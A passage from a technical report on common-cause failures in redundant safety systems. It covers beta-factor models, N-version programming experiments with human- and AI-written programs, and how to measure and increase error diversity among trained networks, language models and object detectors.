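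The basic beta model assumes that every common-cause failure affects all channels in a group. This is harmless for two channels but misleading for three. With β = 0.09, the model predicts about 103 failures per million for the two-of-three vote. The Eckhardt–Lee calculation gives a higher figure, 280, because most joint failures involve exactly two of the three networks.

Kančev and Čepin proposed a modified beta-factor method in 2012, and Shorthill and colleagues apply it to software. It lets a component belong to several groups, each with its own beta. An analyst could therefore represent the coolant vote with one group for each pair of channels and one for all three. The method requires every component in a group to have the same total failure rate, so it suits copies of one network better than diverse networks.

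Analysts normally estimate beta from operating records, but few exist for software. Shorthill and colleagues adapted a 1987 hardware scorecard in which reliability engineers had weighted eight defences against common-cause failure. The software version covers diversity, similarity of inputs, understanding, analysis, human interaction, safety culture, control and testing. An assessor grades each defence from A (poor) to E (ideal), converts the grades to points and divides the total by 100,000 to get beta. The team gave more weight to diversity and human interaction, and set the possible range of beta at 0.001 to 0.999.

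They tried the method on a reactor shutdown system with four divisions, each with its own sensors and two processors that decide whether to shut the reactor down. All eight processors run the same software. Beta was 0.429 for the group of all eight and 0.568 for the two in each division, leaving only 0.3% of software failures confined to individual processors. They note that this result matches their assumption that identical software mostly fails together, so it can't count as independent evidence for the method.

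The result also depends heavily on judgement. Changing the grade for analysis from D to A adds 0.08 to beta, nearly as much as the whole beta of the coolant pair. The scorecard can help engineers compare two designs, but its output is not a measured failure rate. The scorecard has no heading for a shared simulator or training set, so an assessor would have to consider them under diversity.

### The limits of testing

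Butler and Finelli argue that, for the most demanding applications, engineers cannot replace these models with tests that measure how often the complete system fails. These applications allow a failure probability of only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the strictest target on a ten-hour mission runs for about ten billion hours between failures. One test unit would take more than a million years on average to produce its first failure, and 10,000 units running at once would take 114 years.

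Extrapolating from the debugging record still requires too much testing. Butler and Finelli took the failure rates of an experimental program after successive repairs and extended the trend to the required level. Testers would have had to remove about 17 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken 42 years, even if the program had to process only one input a minute in service and the tests ran 1,000 times faster than that.

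Engineers can measure the moderate failure rates of diverse versions and multiply them to estimate a much lower rate for the whole system, but only if the versions fail independently. Three versions that run once per second and each fail once in a million executions would give a voted system about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour if their failures were independent. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Nearly all of the claimed reliability therefore depends on the independence assumption, which engineers would have to test.

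Testing can't establish whether two versions fail independently when their failure rates are very low. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independence predicts a joint failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate is 10⁻⁷. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of a thousand.

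A more elaborate model has the same difficulty. In the formula for system failure, the probability that two versions fail together is not multiplied by another small number, so engineers must know it as precisely as they need to know the failure rate of the whole system. They could predict it from quantities that are easier to measure, but they would have to validate the prediction at the same very low failure rates and on many sets of versions. Experiments can refute independence at moderate reliability, as Knight and Leveson did with 27 programs, but cannot confirm it at very high reliability.

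The argument applies only to statistical evidence about very rare failures. It does not rule out mathematical proof or testing more modest claims. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and that one in 10,000 requires 46,000. The main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK passed a test of this kind.

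By the same calculation, the coolant pair with separate hard demands would need about 22 million demands without a joint failure to support its rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. A fast simulator might run that many, but its errors would carry over to the result. Real bursts of heat are far too rare to provide the evidence.

### Assumptions that trained networks break

The independence model assumes that all demands are equally hard as far as design is concerned. This assumption fails for trained networks as clearly as it does for programs, because situations that are rare in the training data are often harder for all the networks.

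The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that developers draw versions independently from one population. This assumption suits trained networks better than programs in one respect, because an engineer who repeats a training run with new random seeds does draw from a population, and can estimate θ(x) from the fraction of those networks that fail on x. Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody could estimate θ(x) for a new software project, because it would require many independently written programs.

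However, the draws are independent only after the shared ingredients are fixed. Suppose that one simulator in ten has the wrong pump speed, and that every network trained in such a simulator fails on the hard 1% of demands. Averaged over the choice of simulator, θ on those demands is still 0.1. If two teams build their simulators separately, their draws are independent and their networks fail together about 100 times per million demands. If the teams share a simulator, either both networks have the defect or neither does, and the average rises to about 1,000 per million. That is almost as high as the failure rate of a single network, although θ has not changed.

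Littlewood and Miller's model has the same requirement, with a separate population for each method. Two different architectures trained on the same data count as two methods, but their difficulty functions may be almost identical. Their covariance is then nearly as large as the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee formula, and using different architectures adds little.

Testing after training can also break the assumption of independent draws. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. Teams that adjust their networks until they pass the same acceptance tests may remove the defects that differed and leave those that the tests missed. Failures would then be rarer, but a larger share of them would be common, so a beta measured before the adjustments would be too low.

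The Eckhardt–Lee model also assumes that demands arrive independently and that their mix stays constant. If a new supplier doubles the share of hard bursts, the joint failure rate of two networks from one method also doubles. For a controller that acts continuously, we must first decide what counts as a demand. Littlewood and colleagues advise against treating each sensor reading as one, because failures on successive readings are probably correlated and each version's internal memory develops differently. They recommend treating a long stretch of operation, such as a whole flight, as one demand. For the coolant plant, that would be a whole burst of heat.

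*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system in which a network looks for a sign in camera images. The paper treats each missed sign as a random failure with a constant probability, but acknowledges that in the worst case the network fails consistently on a whole sequence of images. If the network misses the sign in one image out of ten and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten successive images is one in ten billion. If the misses all come from an unusual sign that the network never recognises, the chance is one in ten.

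## What experiments with independently written programs found

The Eckhardt–Lee model explains why separately written programs can fail together, but only experiments can show how often they do. These experiments test N-version programming, which runs several such programs side by side and votes on their outputs. The usual experimental design has hardly changed since the 1980s. Many people, or recently many coding agents, each write a program to the same specification, and researchers count the inputs on which two or more of the programs fail.

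### 27 programs for one missile decision

Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of the same Pascal program. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

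To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different 200, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared the program's 241 outputs, nearly all intermediate results, with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases. They counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that the million inputs correspond to about twenty years of service.

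Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, when independence predicted about 126. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although independence predicts an overlap of less than one input.

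The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function the students had to use had limited precision, so the results differed in borderline cases. Two or more of these four programs failed on the same input only eight times, so a shared fault need not produce many shared failures. In another case, students tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times because the rest of their algorithms differed, but the first failed on every input on which the second did.

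Knight and Leveson did not think an unclear specification caused any of the shared faults. They suggested that compilers and tests may catch ordinary slips more easily than misconceptions, so the remaining faults are the ones several people are likely to share. They rejected the assumption of independence only for this one problem and for small programs of up to about 1,000 lines, and said explicitly that the result did not make N-version programming useless.

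### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the technique, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly objected that the students had worked casually, on a small problem and with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students' programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that no controlled experiment had shown that a different process reduces shared failures.

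The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, which had only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. The reply was that a voter detects only failures, and different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence, and their 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left little room for diversity. Later testing found five more faults in the six programs, two of them identical. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the idea that shared faults survive testing longer.

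A third objection concerned the definition of failure. One critic argued that counting every case where a majority of the programs fails is too strict, because a voted system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs agree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no output when needed has also failed. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but less clear for a process that can stop safely, such as the Swedish railway signalling system mentioned in their 1986 paper, which turns the signals red when its two programs disagree.

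The reply is convincing on measurement but does not settle whether the development process matters. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures greatly reduced coincident failures. The critics seem to have been right that process matters, but this reduction does not mean that the programs fail independently.

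### More programmers and many more programs

NASA sponsored a larger study in which 60 programmers from four universities produced 20 versions of an aerospace program. Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly, co-wrote the 1991 paper on the study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with Eckhardt, Caglayan and others. According to the reply, the programmers followed a method close to the one UCLA recommended, but their programs still did not fail independently.

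Voting helped in both experiments. The average NASA program failed on 0.6% of 921,000 inputs, while the average group of three failed on 0.02%, a thirtyfold improvement. For the 1986 programs, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, about an eighteenfold improvement. If those programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

Twenty or 27 programs are a small sample for estimating how often two programs fail together, so van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification for an online programming contest. Almeida and colleagues recently used the same archive to measure how much pairing reduces failures in systems that fail only if both programs do. For a problem called "3n+1", they started with 15,295 usable programs written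 by people and discarded the worst until the rest failed on one input in 10,000 on average. Pairs of the remaining programs failed 168 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, pairs would have failed 10,000 times less often.

Their larger gains for still more reliable groups are weaker evidence of diversity. When the average failure rate is one in ten million, pairs of human programs fail about 1,900 times less often than single ones. But there were only 5,000 test inputs, so any faulty program has a measured failure rate of at least one in 5,000. An average of one in ten million therefore means that at most one program in 2,000 is faulty. Even if all the faulty programs failed on the same single input, random pairing would reduce failures by a factor of 2,000, because a faulty program would nearly always have a faultless partner. So the figure of 1,900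 is no evidence that the faulty programs fail on different inputs.

### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code. They used 23 models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked each for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case admission test. Most of the others produced no program or one that crashed.

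On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The team rejected independence as firmly as its predecessors had. It also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and combined the outputs of each group by voting. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for the triples, and 11,844 triples never failed. The team regards this as strong evidence that the technique is useful.

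The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, which make up nearly all of the 429. The 5,406 triples that contain at least two of these 18 programs also fail on all 419, so the shared defect affects 31% of triples, compared with 37.5% of single programs. It accounts for about 157 of the 387 failures of an average program, and for practically all of the 131 that remain after voting. Most of the improvement came from the other 230 failures, which voting almost eliminates and most of which come from the one very poor program. Voting among these programs was excellent protection against a defect in one program, but it reduced the failures from the shared defect by only about a sixth.

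This also shows a weakness in counting coincident failures, because an input on which 18 programs fail counts the same as one on which two fail. The ratio of observed to expected coincidences is about 4, compared with 10 in 1986, even though a larger share of the programs fails at once.

### Hard requirements and ambiguous ones

The shared failures came mainly from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter is enough, so the program can wrongly report that the points do not fit. The mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' models, though none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input.

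The specification really is ambiguous for two other conditions, which involve angles. It allows a program to compare either the angle between two lines or 360° minus that angle. As with the cosines of 1986, the two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the prescribed comparison function. Some programs written by a Gemini model used a different angle from the reference program and failed in borderline cases.

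Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits the failures involving angles better than those involving circles, where the requirement is clear but the geometry is hard. The difference matters in practice because adding a sentence to the specification can remove an ambiguity but can't make a hard requirement easier for any of the teams. An example with a flat triangle would probably have helped here, but someone would have had to anticipate that case.

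### Two other studies of generated code

Almeida and colleagues also had 14 language models solve three contest problems in four programming languages, and paired the thousands of usable programs with each other and with the human ones. When single programs for "3n+1" failed on one in 10,000 inputs, pairing two generated programs reduced failures by a factor of about 3,300, and pairing a generated program with a human one reduced them by a factor of about 6,300. Human and generated programs tended to fail on different inputs. On roughly three quarters of the test inputs for this problem, about 43% of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of those from commercial models did.

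The result differed on another problem, "Factors and Factorials", where pairing reduced failures more for human programs (by a factor of about 2,100) than for generated ones (about 1,200), when single programs failed once in 100,000 inputs. Most generated programs for this problem failed nearly every test, perhaps because of output formatting. Some of the gains are also misleading. Pairing human programs with those from smaller, freely available models cut failures by a factor of 2.9 million, but the team attributes the low failure rate of those pairs almost entirely to the human program.

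*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks, using 224 contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Their measure is also stricter, since a program or a vote counts as reliable only if it passes every test for a problem. By this measure, reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. These gains were less than half of what independent failures would have allowed, and about a quarter when the programs came from the same model.

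The studies differ on how much using different programming languages helps. Almeida and colleagues call a change of language an effective way to make failures differ, and report a gain of more than 44,000 for generated C++ and Java pairs. But that figure comes from one of the very reliable groups, where a few faulty programs determine the result. Nogueira and colleagues found that different languages helped only a little and different models considerably more. In the missile experiment, programs in all three languages failed on the same 419 inputs. These last two results are probably a better guide to what an engineer can expect.

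Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying mistake: they used totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Different failure patterns can therefore make programs seem more diverse than they are.

The table gives average failures per million inputs for the studies that measured them. The last column is calculated from the failure rates of the single programs.

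| Study | Combination | One program | Combined | Combined, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 student programs | Vote of three | 700 | 40 | 1 |
| Eckhardt and colleagues, 20 programs | Vote of three | 6,000 | 200 | at most 110 |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 generated programs | Vote of three | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |
| Almeida and colleagues, human programs for "3n+1" | Both must fail | 100 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
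| Almeida and colleagues, generated programs for "3n+1" | Both must fail | 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Almeida and colleagues, one human and one generated program for "3n+1" | Both must fail | 100 | 0.016 | 0.01 |

### Several versions or one better version

Combining programs helped on average in each of these studies, but three programs cost more than one, and the money could have gone into improving a single program. Hatton analysed the 1986 data in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* (1997) and judged diverse channels significantly better than the best available practice for a single program, especially where failure is expensive, and cost-effective in the long run. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), however, Lui Sha argued in 2001 that a team with a limited budget should almost always spend all of it on one reliable program,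 even if the failures of three programs would be uncorrelated.

In the 1986 data, voting reduced the average from 700 failures per million to 40, at about three times the cost of writing one program. Suppose the owner had instead run a single program on another 10,000 random inputs and correctly repaired every fault that appeared. By a rough estimate, the average would have fallen to about 12 per million if each faulty program had a single fault, and to no more than about 60 if the failures came from all 45 faults. The two options are therefore about equally good, provided that somebody knows the correct answer for all 10,000 inputs. Knight and Leveson got the answers from a reference program, in effect a 28th version that they trusted more than the others. Without such a source, testers have to work out the answers by hand and may overlook the same cases as the programmers. The reply to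 the critics mentions a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, accept that diverse software is more reliable than a single version "on average", but an owner installs one particular combination. In the coding-agent experiment, a single program picked at random had a 56% chance of never failing, compared with 68% for a random triple. An owner who already had one of the 27 faultless programs could not improve reliability by adding two others, and would reduce it if both had the circle mistake. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination of models more reliable than the best single model, which passed every test 98% of the time.

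Coding agents have made additional versions cheap to write, which weakens the cost argument against using several, but finding out which version is best is still expensive. Where engineers can check answers independently, they should probably spend first on testing one program well. Voting is most useful where they can't, because it removes failures that occur in only one version without anyone having to find them. Under either policy, failures shared by several versions remain until someone thinks of a test that reveals them.

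### What carries over to trained controllers

Engineers also have reason not to assume that trained networks fail independently, since some situations are harder than others for networks, as they are for programmers. They can use the same method as the experiments, running all the candidate networks on the same inputs and comparing the number of joint failures with the number that the individual failure rates would predict under independence. They should also record how many networks fail on each input, because the total alone would not have revealed the 18 programs with the same defect.

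The 18-fold and 30-fold improvements from voting do not apply to learned controllers. They were measured on small programs with exact requirements and answers that were either right or wrong. Each input was a separate case, whereas a coolant controller's command changes the temperature it reads next. The researchers could correct a fault without disturbing the rest of the program, which retraining a network does not guarantee. They also had a reference program, which the coolant plant's owner lacks.

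Faults also arise differently in a network, which can acquire them from its training examples. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart by placing a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of it. The trained detector often classified the whole panel as a bed, an error that a clearer specification would not have prevented. The picture had a wide white border, and the team suspected that the training images had shown objects in different surroundings.

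The coding-agent experiments come closer to this situation, because trained models wrote the programs. Models from competing vendors made the same geometric mistake, possibly because they had learned from much the same text, so using different vendors did not make the programs diverse. But the programs themselves were ordinary code, not trained on data, so only experiments on trained models can measure how often trained controllers fail together.

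## Making learned controllers diverse and measuring the result

Engineers can make two trained networks differ by changing the random seed, architecture, training data, training objective, pretrained base, sensor type or physical quantity measured. These changes are listed in a plausible order, from the one expected to separate the networks' failures least to the one expected to separate them most. A new seed leaves every entry in the inventory shared. A second set of instruments replaces the sensor entry and usually requires the team to collect new data and retrain as well. Most experiments that test this order use networks that recognise images or answer questions, and comparing the results requires a measure of how much two networks' errors overlap.

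### Measures of overlap

Suppose the coolant engineers test networks A and B on the same 10,000 bursts of heat, with each network controlling the plant in its own simulation run, and count the outcomes.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 9,840 | 60 | 9,900 |
| A fails | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 9,920 | 80 | 10,000 |

The joint failure rate J is the share of demands on which both networks fail:

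J = 20 / 10,000 = 0.2%

If A and B failed independently, at rates of e_A = 0.01 and e_B = 0.008, their joint failure rate would be e_A × e_B = 0.00008, or 0.8 joint failures in 10,000 demands. The observed number is 25 times higher.

Researchers who compare models often report how far their errors agree beyond chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a common measure called error consistency:

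κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of demands on which the networks are both right or both wrong, and c_exp = (1 − e_A)(1 − e_B) + e_A e_B is the share expected if they fail independently. In the example, c_obs is 0.986 and c_exp is 0.982, so κ is about 0.22. κ is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when the networks always fail on the same demands.

The raw agreement of 98.6% is uninformative, because two reliable networks agree nearly all the time. κ can also mislead, because a value of 0.22 looks fairly close to independence even though joint failures are 25 times as frequent as independence would predict. A safety calculation therefore needs J itself. When two channels fail rarely and equally often, κ is almost the same as the beta factor, and both are about 0.09 for the earlier pair of coolant networks from one method.

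Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each model gives. Goel's team therefore proposed CAPA, for multiple-choice questions, which keeps the formula for κ but changes both terms. Observed agreement becomes the average over all questions of Σ p_A(o) p_B(o), where p_A(o) and p_B(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. Chance agreement becomes

q_A q_B + (1 − q_A)(1 − q_B) × average of 1/(k − 1)

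where q is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option and k is the number of options. This suits models that choose from a list. In the coolant plant, two flows that are both too low will overheat the vessel whether or not they are equally low, so J and κ are more useful there.

N-version machine learning, which runs several trained models on one task, has its own pair of measures. According to Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Machida proposed them in 2019. In the same year, a project called NV-DNN separately counted the errors that only one model made and those that all models made. If S is the set of test inputs and E_i the inputs on which model i is wrong, Machida's measures are:

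- Coverage of errors: Cov = 1 − |E_1 ∩ … ∩ E_n| / |S|
- Certainty of accurate prediction: Cer = 1 − |E_1 ∪ … ∪ E_n| / |S|

Cov is the share of inputs on which at least one model is right, and Cer is the share on which all are right. For networks A and B, Cov is 1 − J, or 0.998, and Cer is 1 − 160/10,000, or 0.984. Any vote's success rate lies between the two. With three networks, only inputs on which all three fail lower Cov, but a two-of-three vote can fail when two do. A high Cov therefore doesn't prove that a vote will work.

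### Seeds, architectures, data and objectives

Retraining with a new seed takes only computing time. It changes which inputs cause failures where the training data allow several equally good solutions, but the data, simulator and reward stay the same. A different architecture changes which patterns a network can use or learns most easily. For example, a coolant network with a longer input window may detect a slow leak that the other network misses. The team then has to tune and maintain a second design, and both networks still learn from the same records.

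Training the networks on different data can separate their failures further, because each network's data then omits different situations. One coolant network could learn from plant records and another from a simulator that a separate team built. Collecting a second data set is expensive, while splitting the existing one leaves each network with fewer examples. Both networks still share the written requirement and usually the sensors.

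Designers could train two networks on different objectives, for example by having one imitate experienced operators and the other maximise a reward. The first would probably be weakest in situations the operators never met, and the second where the reward is wrong. This requires a second training process, and the two networks may still share a simulator.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested much of this order on image classifiers. They compared 82 networks with one base network, a standard design named ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The main comparison used only networks that classify 74–78% of the photographs correctly, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. For each pair, they measured how often exactly one network was right and how accurate the two were with their outputs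 combined. The κ values below follow from the published accuracies.

| Difference from the base network | Exactly one network right | κ | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 8.5% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| Training settings | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.77 | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training objective | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.66 | 77.9–78.4% |
| Training data, often with a new objective | 12.5–23.0% | 0.37–0.65 | 79.7–83.4% |
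| Independent errors, for comparison | about 36% | 0 | – |

The order holds on average, but the ranges overlap. One network with a different architecture and the same data had errors that differed more from the base network's than those of either of the two networks with a different objective. Extra data alone made little difference for one network whose additional photographs came from a larger edition of ImageNet. Exactly one network in the pair was right in only 12.5% of cases.

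The largest separation came from networks trained with both different data and a different objective. They learned to match images with text, using collections that other teams had gathered independently of ImageNet. One of them, ALIGN, classified 75.5% of the photographs correctly, and combining it with the base network raised accuracy to 83.4%. Even for this pair, exactly one network was right on only 23% of the photographs, well below the 36% expected if their errors were independent. The experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

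The networks also made errors on different subjects. The network CLIP did better on man-made things and the base network did better on nature, which the researchers tentatively attribute to CLIP's training data. A redundant controller needs one channel to be strong where the other is weak in this way. But the classifiers were wrong on about a quarter of the photographs, and a coolant controller with that failure rate would be useless. Many errors at that rate are ordinary ones that another network easily avoids, so the rare failures of a good controller may overlap more.

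### Shared bases and correlated language models

Starting two channels from different pretrained base models keeps them from both inheriting the weaknesses of a single base. However, the owner has to license or train a second base, and the two bases may still have learned from much the same material. Language models allow a large test of whether different bases share weaknesses, because many companies train them and public leaderboards store their answers.

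*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from one leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from another leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

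On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and about 8 points higher when they shared an architecture. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so changing both supplier and architecture removes only a modest part of the agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies and architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA.

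Results for individual pairs of models show why the inventory has to trace where each model came from. When two Llama models from Meta, one of which adds image input to a text model, both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as their common origin would suggest. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An engineer who chose those two as diverse channels would have ended up with almost the same errors in both.

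These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, which is the joint failure rate. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random choice predicts. The study tested the effects of company, architecture, size and accuracy. Shared training data could explain the remaining agreement, but the study did not measure its effect.

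A majority vote among such models can be less accurate than the best single model and fall well short of Cov. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so Cov was 0.984, but voting could not identify which model was right. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model is a demanding benchmark, because the owner would have to know in advance which model it is.

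Correlated errors also make tests less reliable when one model marks another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Coolant engineers would have the same problem if they used one trained network to check the others.

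### Rewarding disagreement

Engineers can also train several networks together and reward them for differing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied four such methods. In simplified form, training minimises

average loss of the networks − λ × diversity

where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is and λ sets the size of the reward. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. One of their measures of diversity is the average loss of the individual networks minus the loss of their averaged prediction, which is zero when all the networks predict the same. Other measures use the variance of the networks' predictions, or a statistical distance between them.

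The team trained 574 groups of image classifiers, mostly with four networks in each group. Rewarding disagreement within a group improved 73% of 86 groups of small networks. It made 61% of 134 groups of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, groups of three ordinary ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy, and a strong reward for disagreement (λ = 0.9) reduced this to 70.16%.

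This happens because the reward also acts on inputs the networks already classify correctly. Large classifiers are correct and confident on most inputs, and on those inputs they can differ only if at least one gives the correct class a lower probability. Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.9. Training that pushes them apart to 0.99 and 0.6 lowers the average to about 0.8. When Abe's team examined the inputs on which the rewarded networks disagreed most, they found that ordinary groups of networks would have classified most of them correctly.

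This objection is weaker for controllers than it looks. A coolant network outputs a quantity, so one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that large networks trained to predict quantities could benefit from the reward. They judged each group by its combined prediction rather than its joint failure rate, whereas a safety engineer may accept worse channels if they fail together less often. If the reward doubled each coolant network's failure rate from 1.1 to 2.2 per thousand demands but cut beta from 0.09 to 0.02, the pair's joint failures would fall from about 100 to 44 per million.

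A more serious limitation is that the networks learn to disagree only on the training inputs. If the simulated pumps start faster than those in the real plant, the networks might disagree about which pump to start first but all start the pumps too late.

Abe's team also built more than 1,000 groups from networks that others had trained separately, some with mixed architectures and some with identical ones. At equal individual accuracy, mixed architectures did slightly better. Choosing more accurate networks helped far more, even though these made very similar predictions. So for average accuracy, using better networks seems to help more than mixing architectures, but this may not hold for the rare demands on which every accurate network fails.

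### Object detectors in a simulated car

Nagao and Machida's experiment is closer to a safety function. They drove a simulated car through a town in CARLA, a driving simulator, and recorded 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras. The simulator supplied the true position of every object. One image can contain several objects, so the original Cov would count it as a complete failure if every network missed at least one of them. The new versions count object by object:

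- Cov_OD = 1 − average over images of |E_1(x) ∩ … ∩ E_n(x)| / |O(x)|
- Cer_OD = 1 − average over images of |E_1(x) ∪ … ∪ E_n(x)| / |O(x)|

E_i(x) is the set of objects in image x that network i missed or falsely reported, and O(x) is the set of all real and falsely reported objects. An image with no objects of either kind counts as error-free.

They first compared two ways of adding diversity. A single network with one camera had a Cov_OD of 0.806. Feeding the same network from all five cameras raised this to 0.903. Two different networks on one camera did just as well, at 0.904, and five different networks reached 0.956. The cameras stood only 30 centimetres apart, so they had nearly the same view and would all have met the same fog or glare.

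They then tested every pair and every group of three from seven networks. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, had a Cov_OD of 0.929. Pairs of YOLO networks, which were three generations of one design, scored between 0.84 and 0.86. However, the worst of the 21 pairs also had different architectures, combining SSD with one of the YOLO networks.

The published figures also allow a rough comparison with what independent errors would produce, because Cov_OD and Cer_OD together give the sum of a pair's error rates. For both pairs considered here, independence predicts joint errors on at most 4% of objects. FCOS and SSD, the best pair, erred together on about 7%, roughly twice that figure. Two of the YOLO networks, which are similar to each other, erred together on about 15%, about four times that figure.

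Better coverage did not reliably produce better output. The team scored the combined detections by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed objects and false detections. The best single network scored 0.588. With a majority vote, none of the 35 groups of three networks scored above 0.571. Accepting every object that any network reported raised the best score for a group of three to 0.593. The highest score, 0.609, came from a group of four when at least two networks had to agree.

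Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third network that has a low Cer_OD with each of the first two, because such a network behaves differently from both. Their example supports this only weakly, since the recommended network raised Cov_OD to 0.947 and the alternative reached 0.941. The rule can also favour a bad candidate, because a network that makes more mistakes also lowers Cer_OD. Comparing the joint failures of all three networks directly would be safer.

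All 2,000 images came from one simulated town, and many probably show the same vehicles, so they represent far fewer separate situations. The detectors also did not steer or brake, so a small difference between two networks could not grow or disappear over a manoeuvre, as it can with controllers.

### Different sensors and Mobileye's claim

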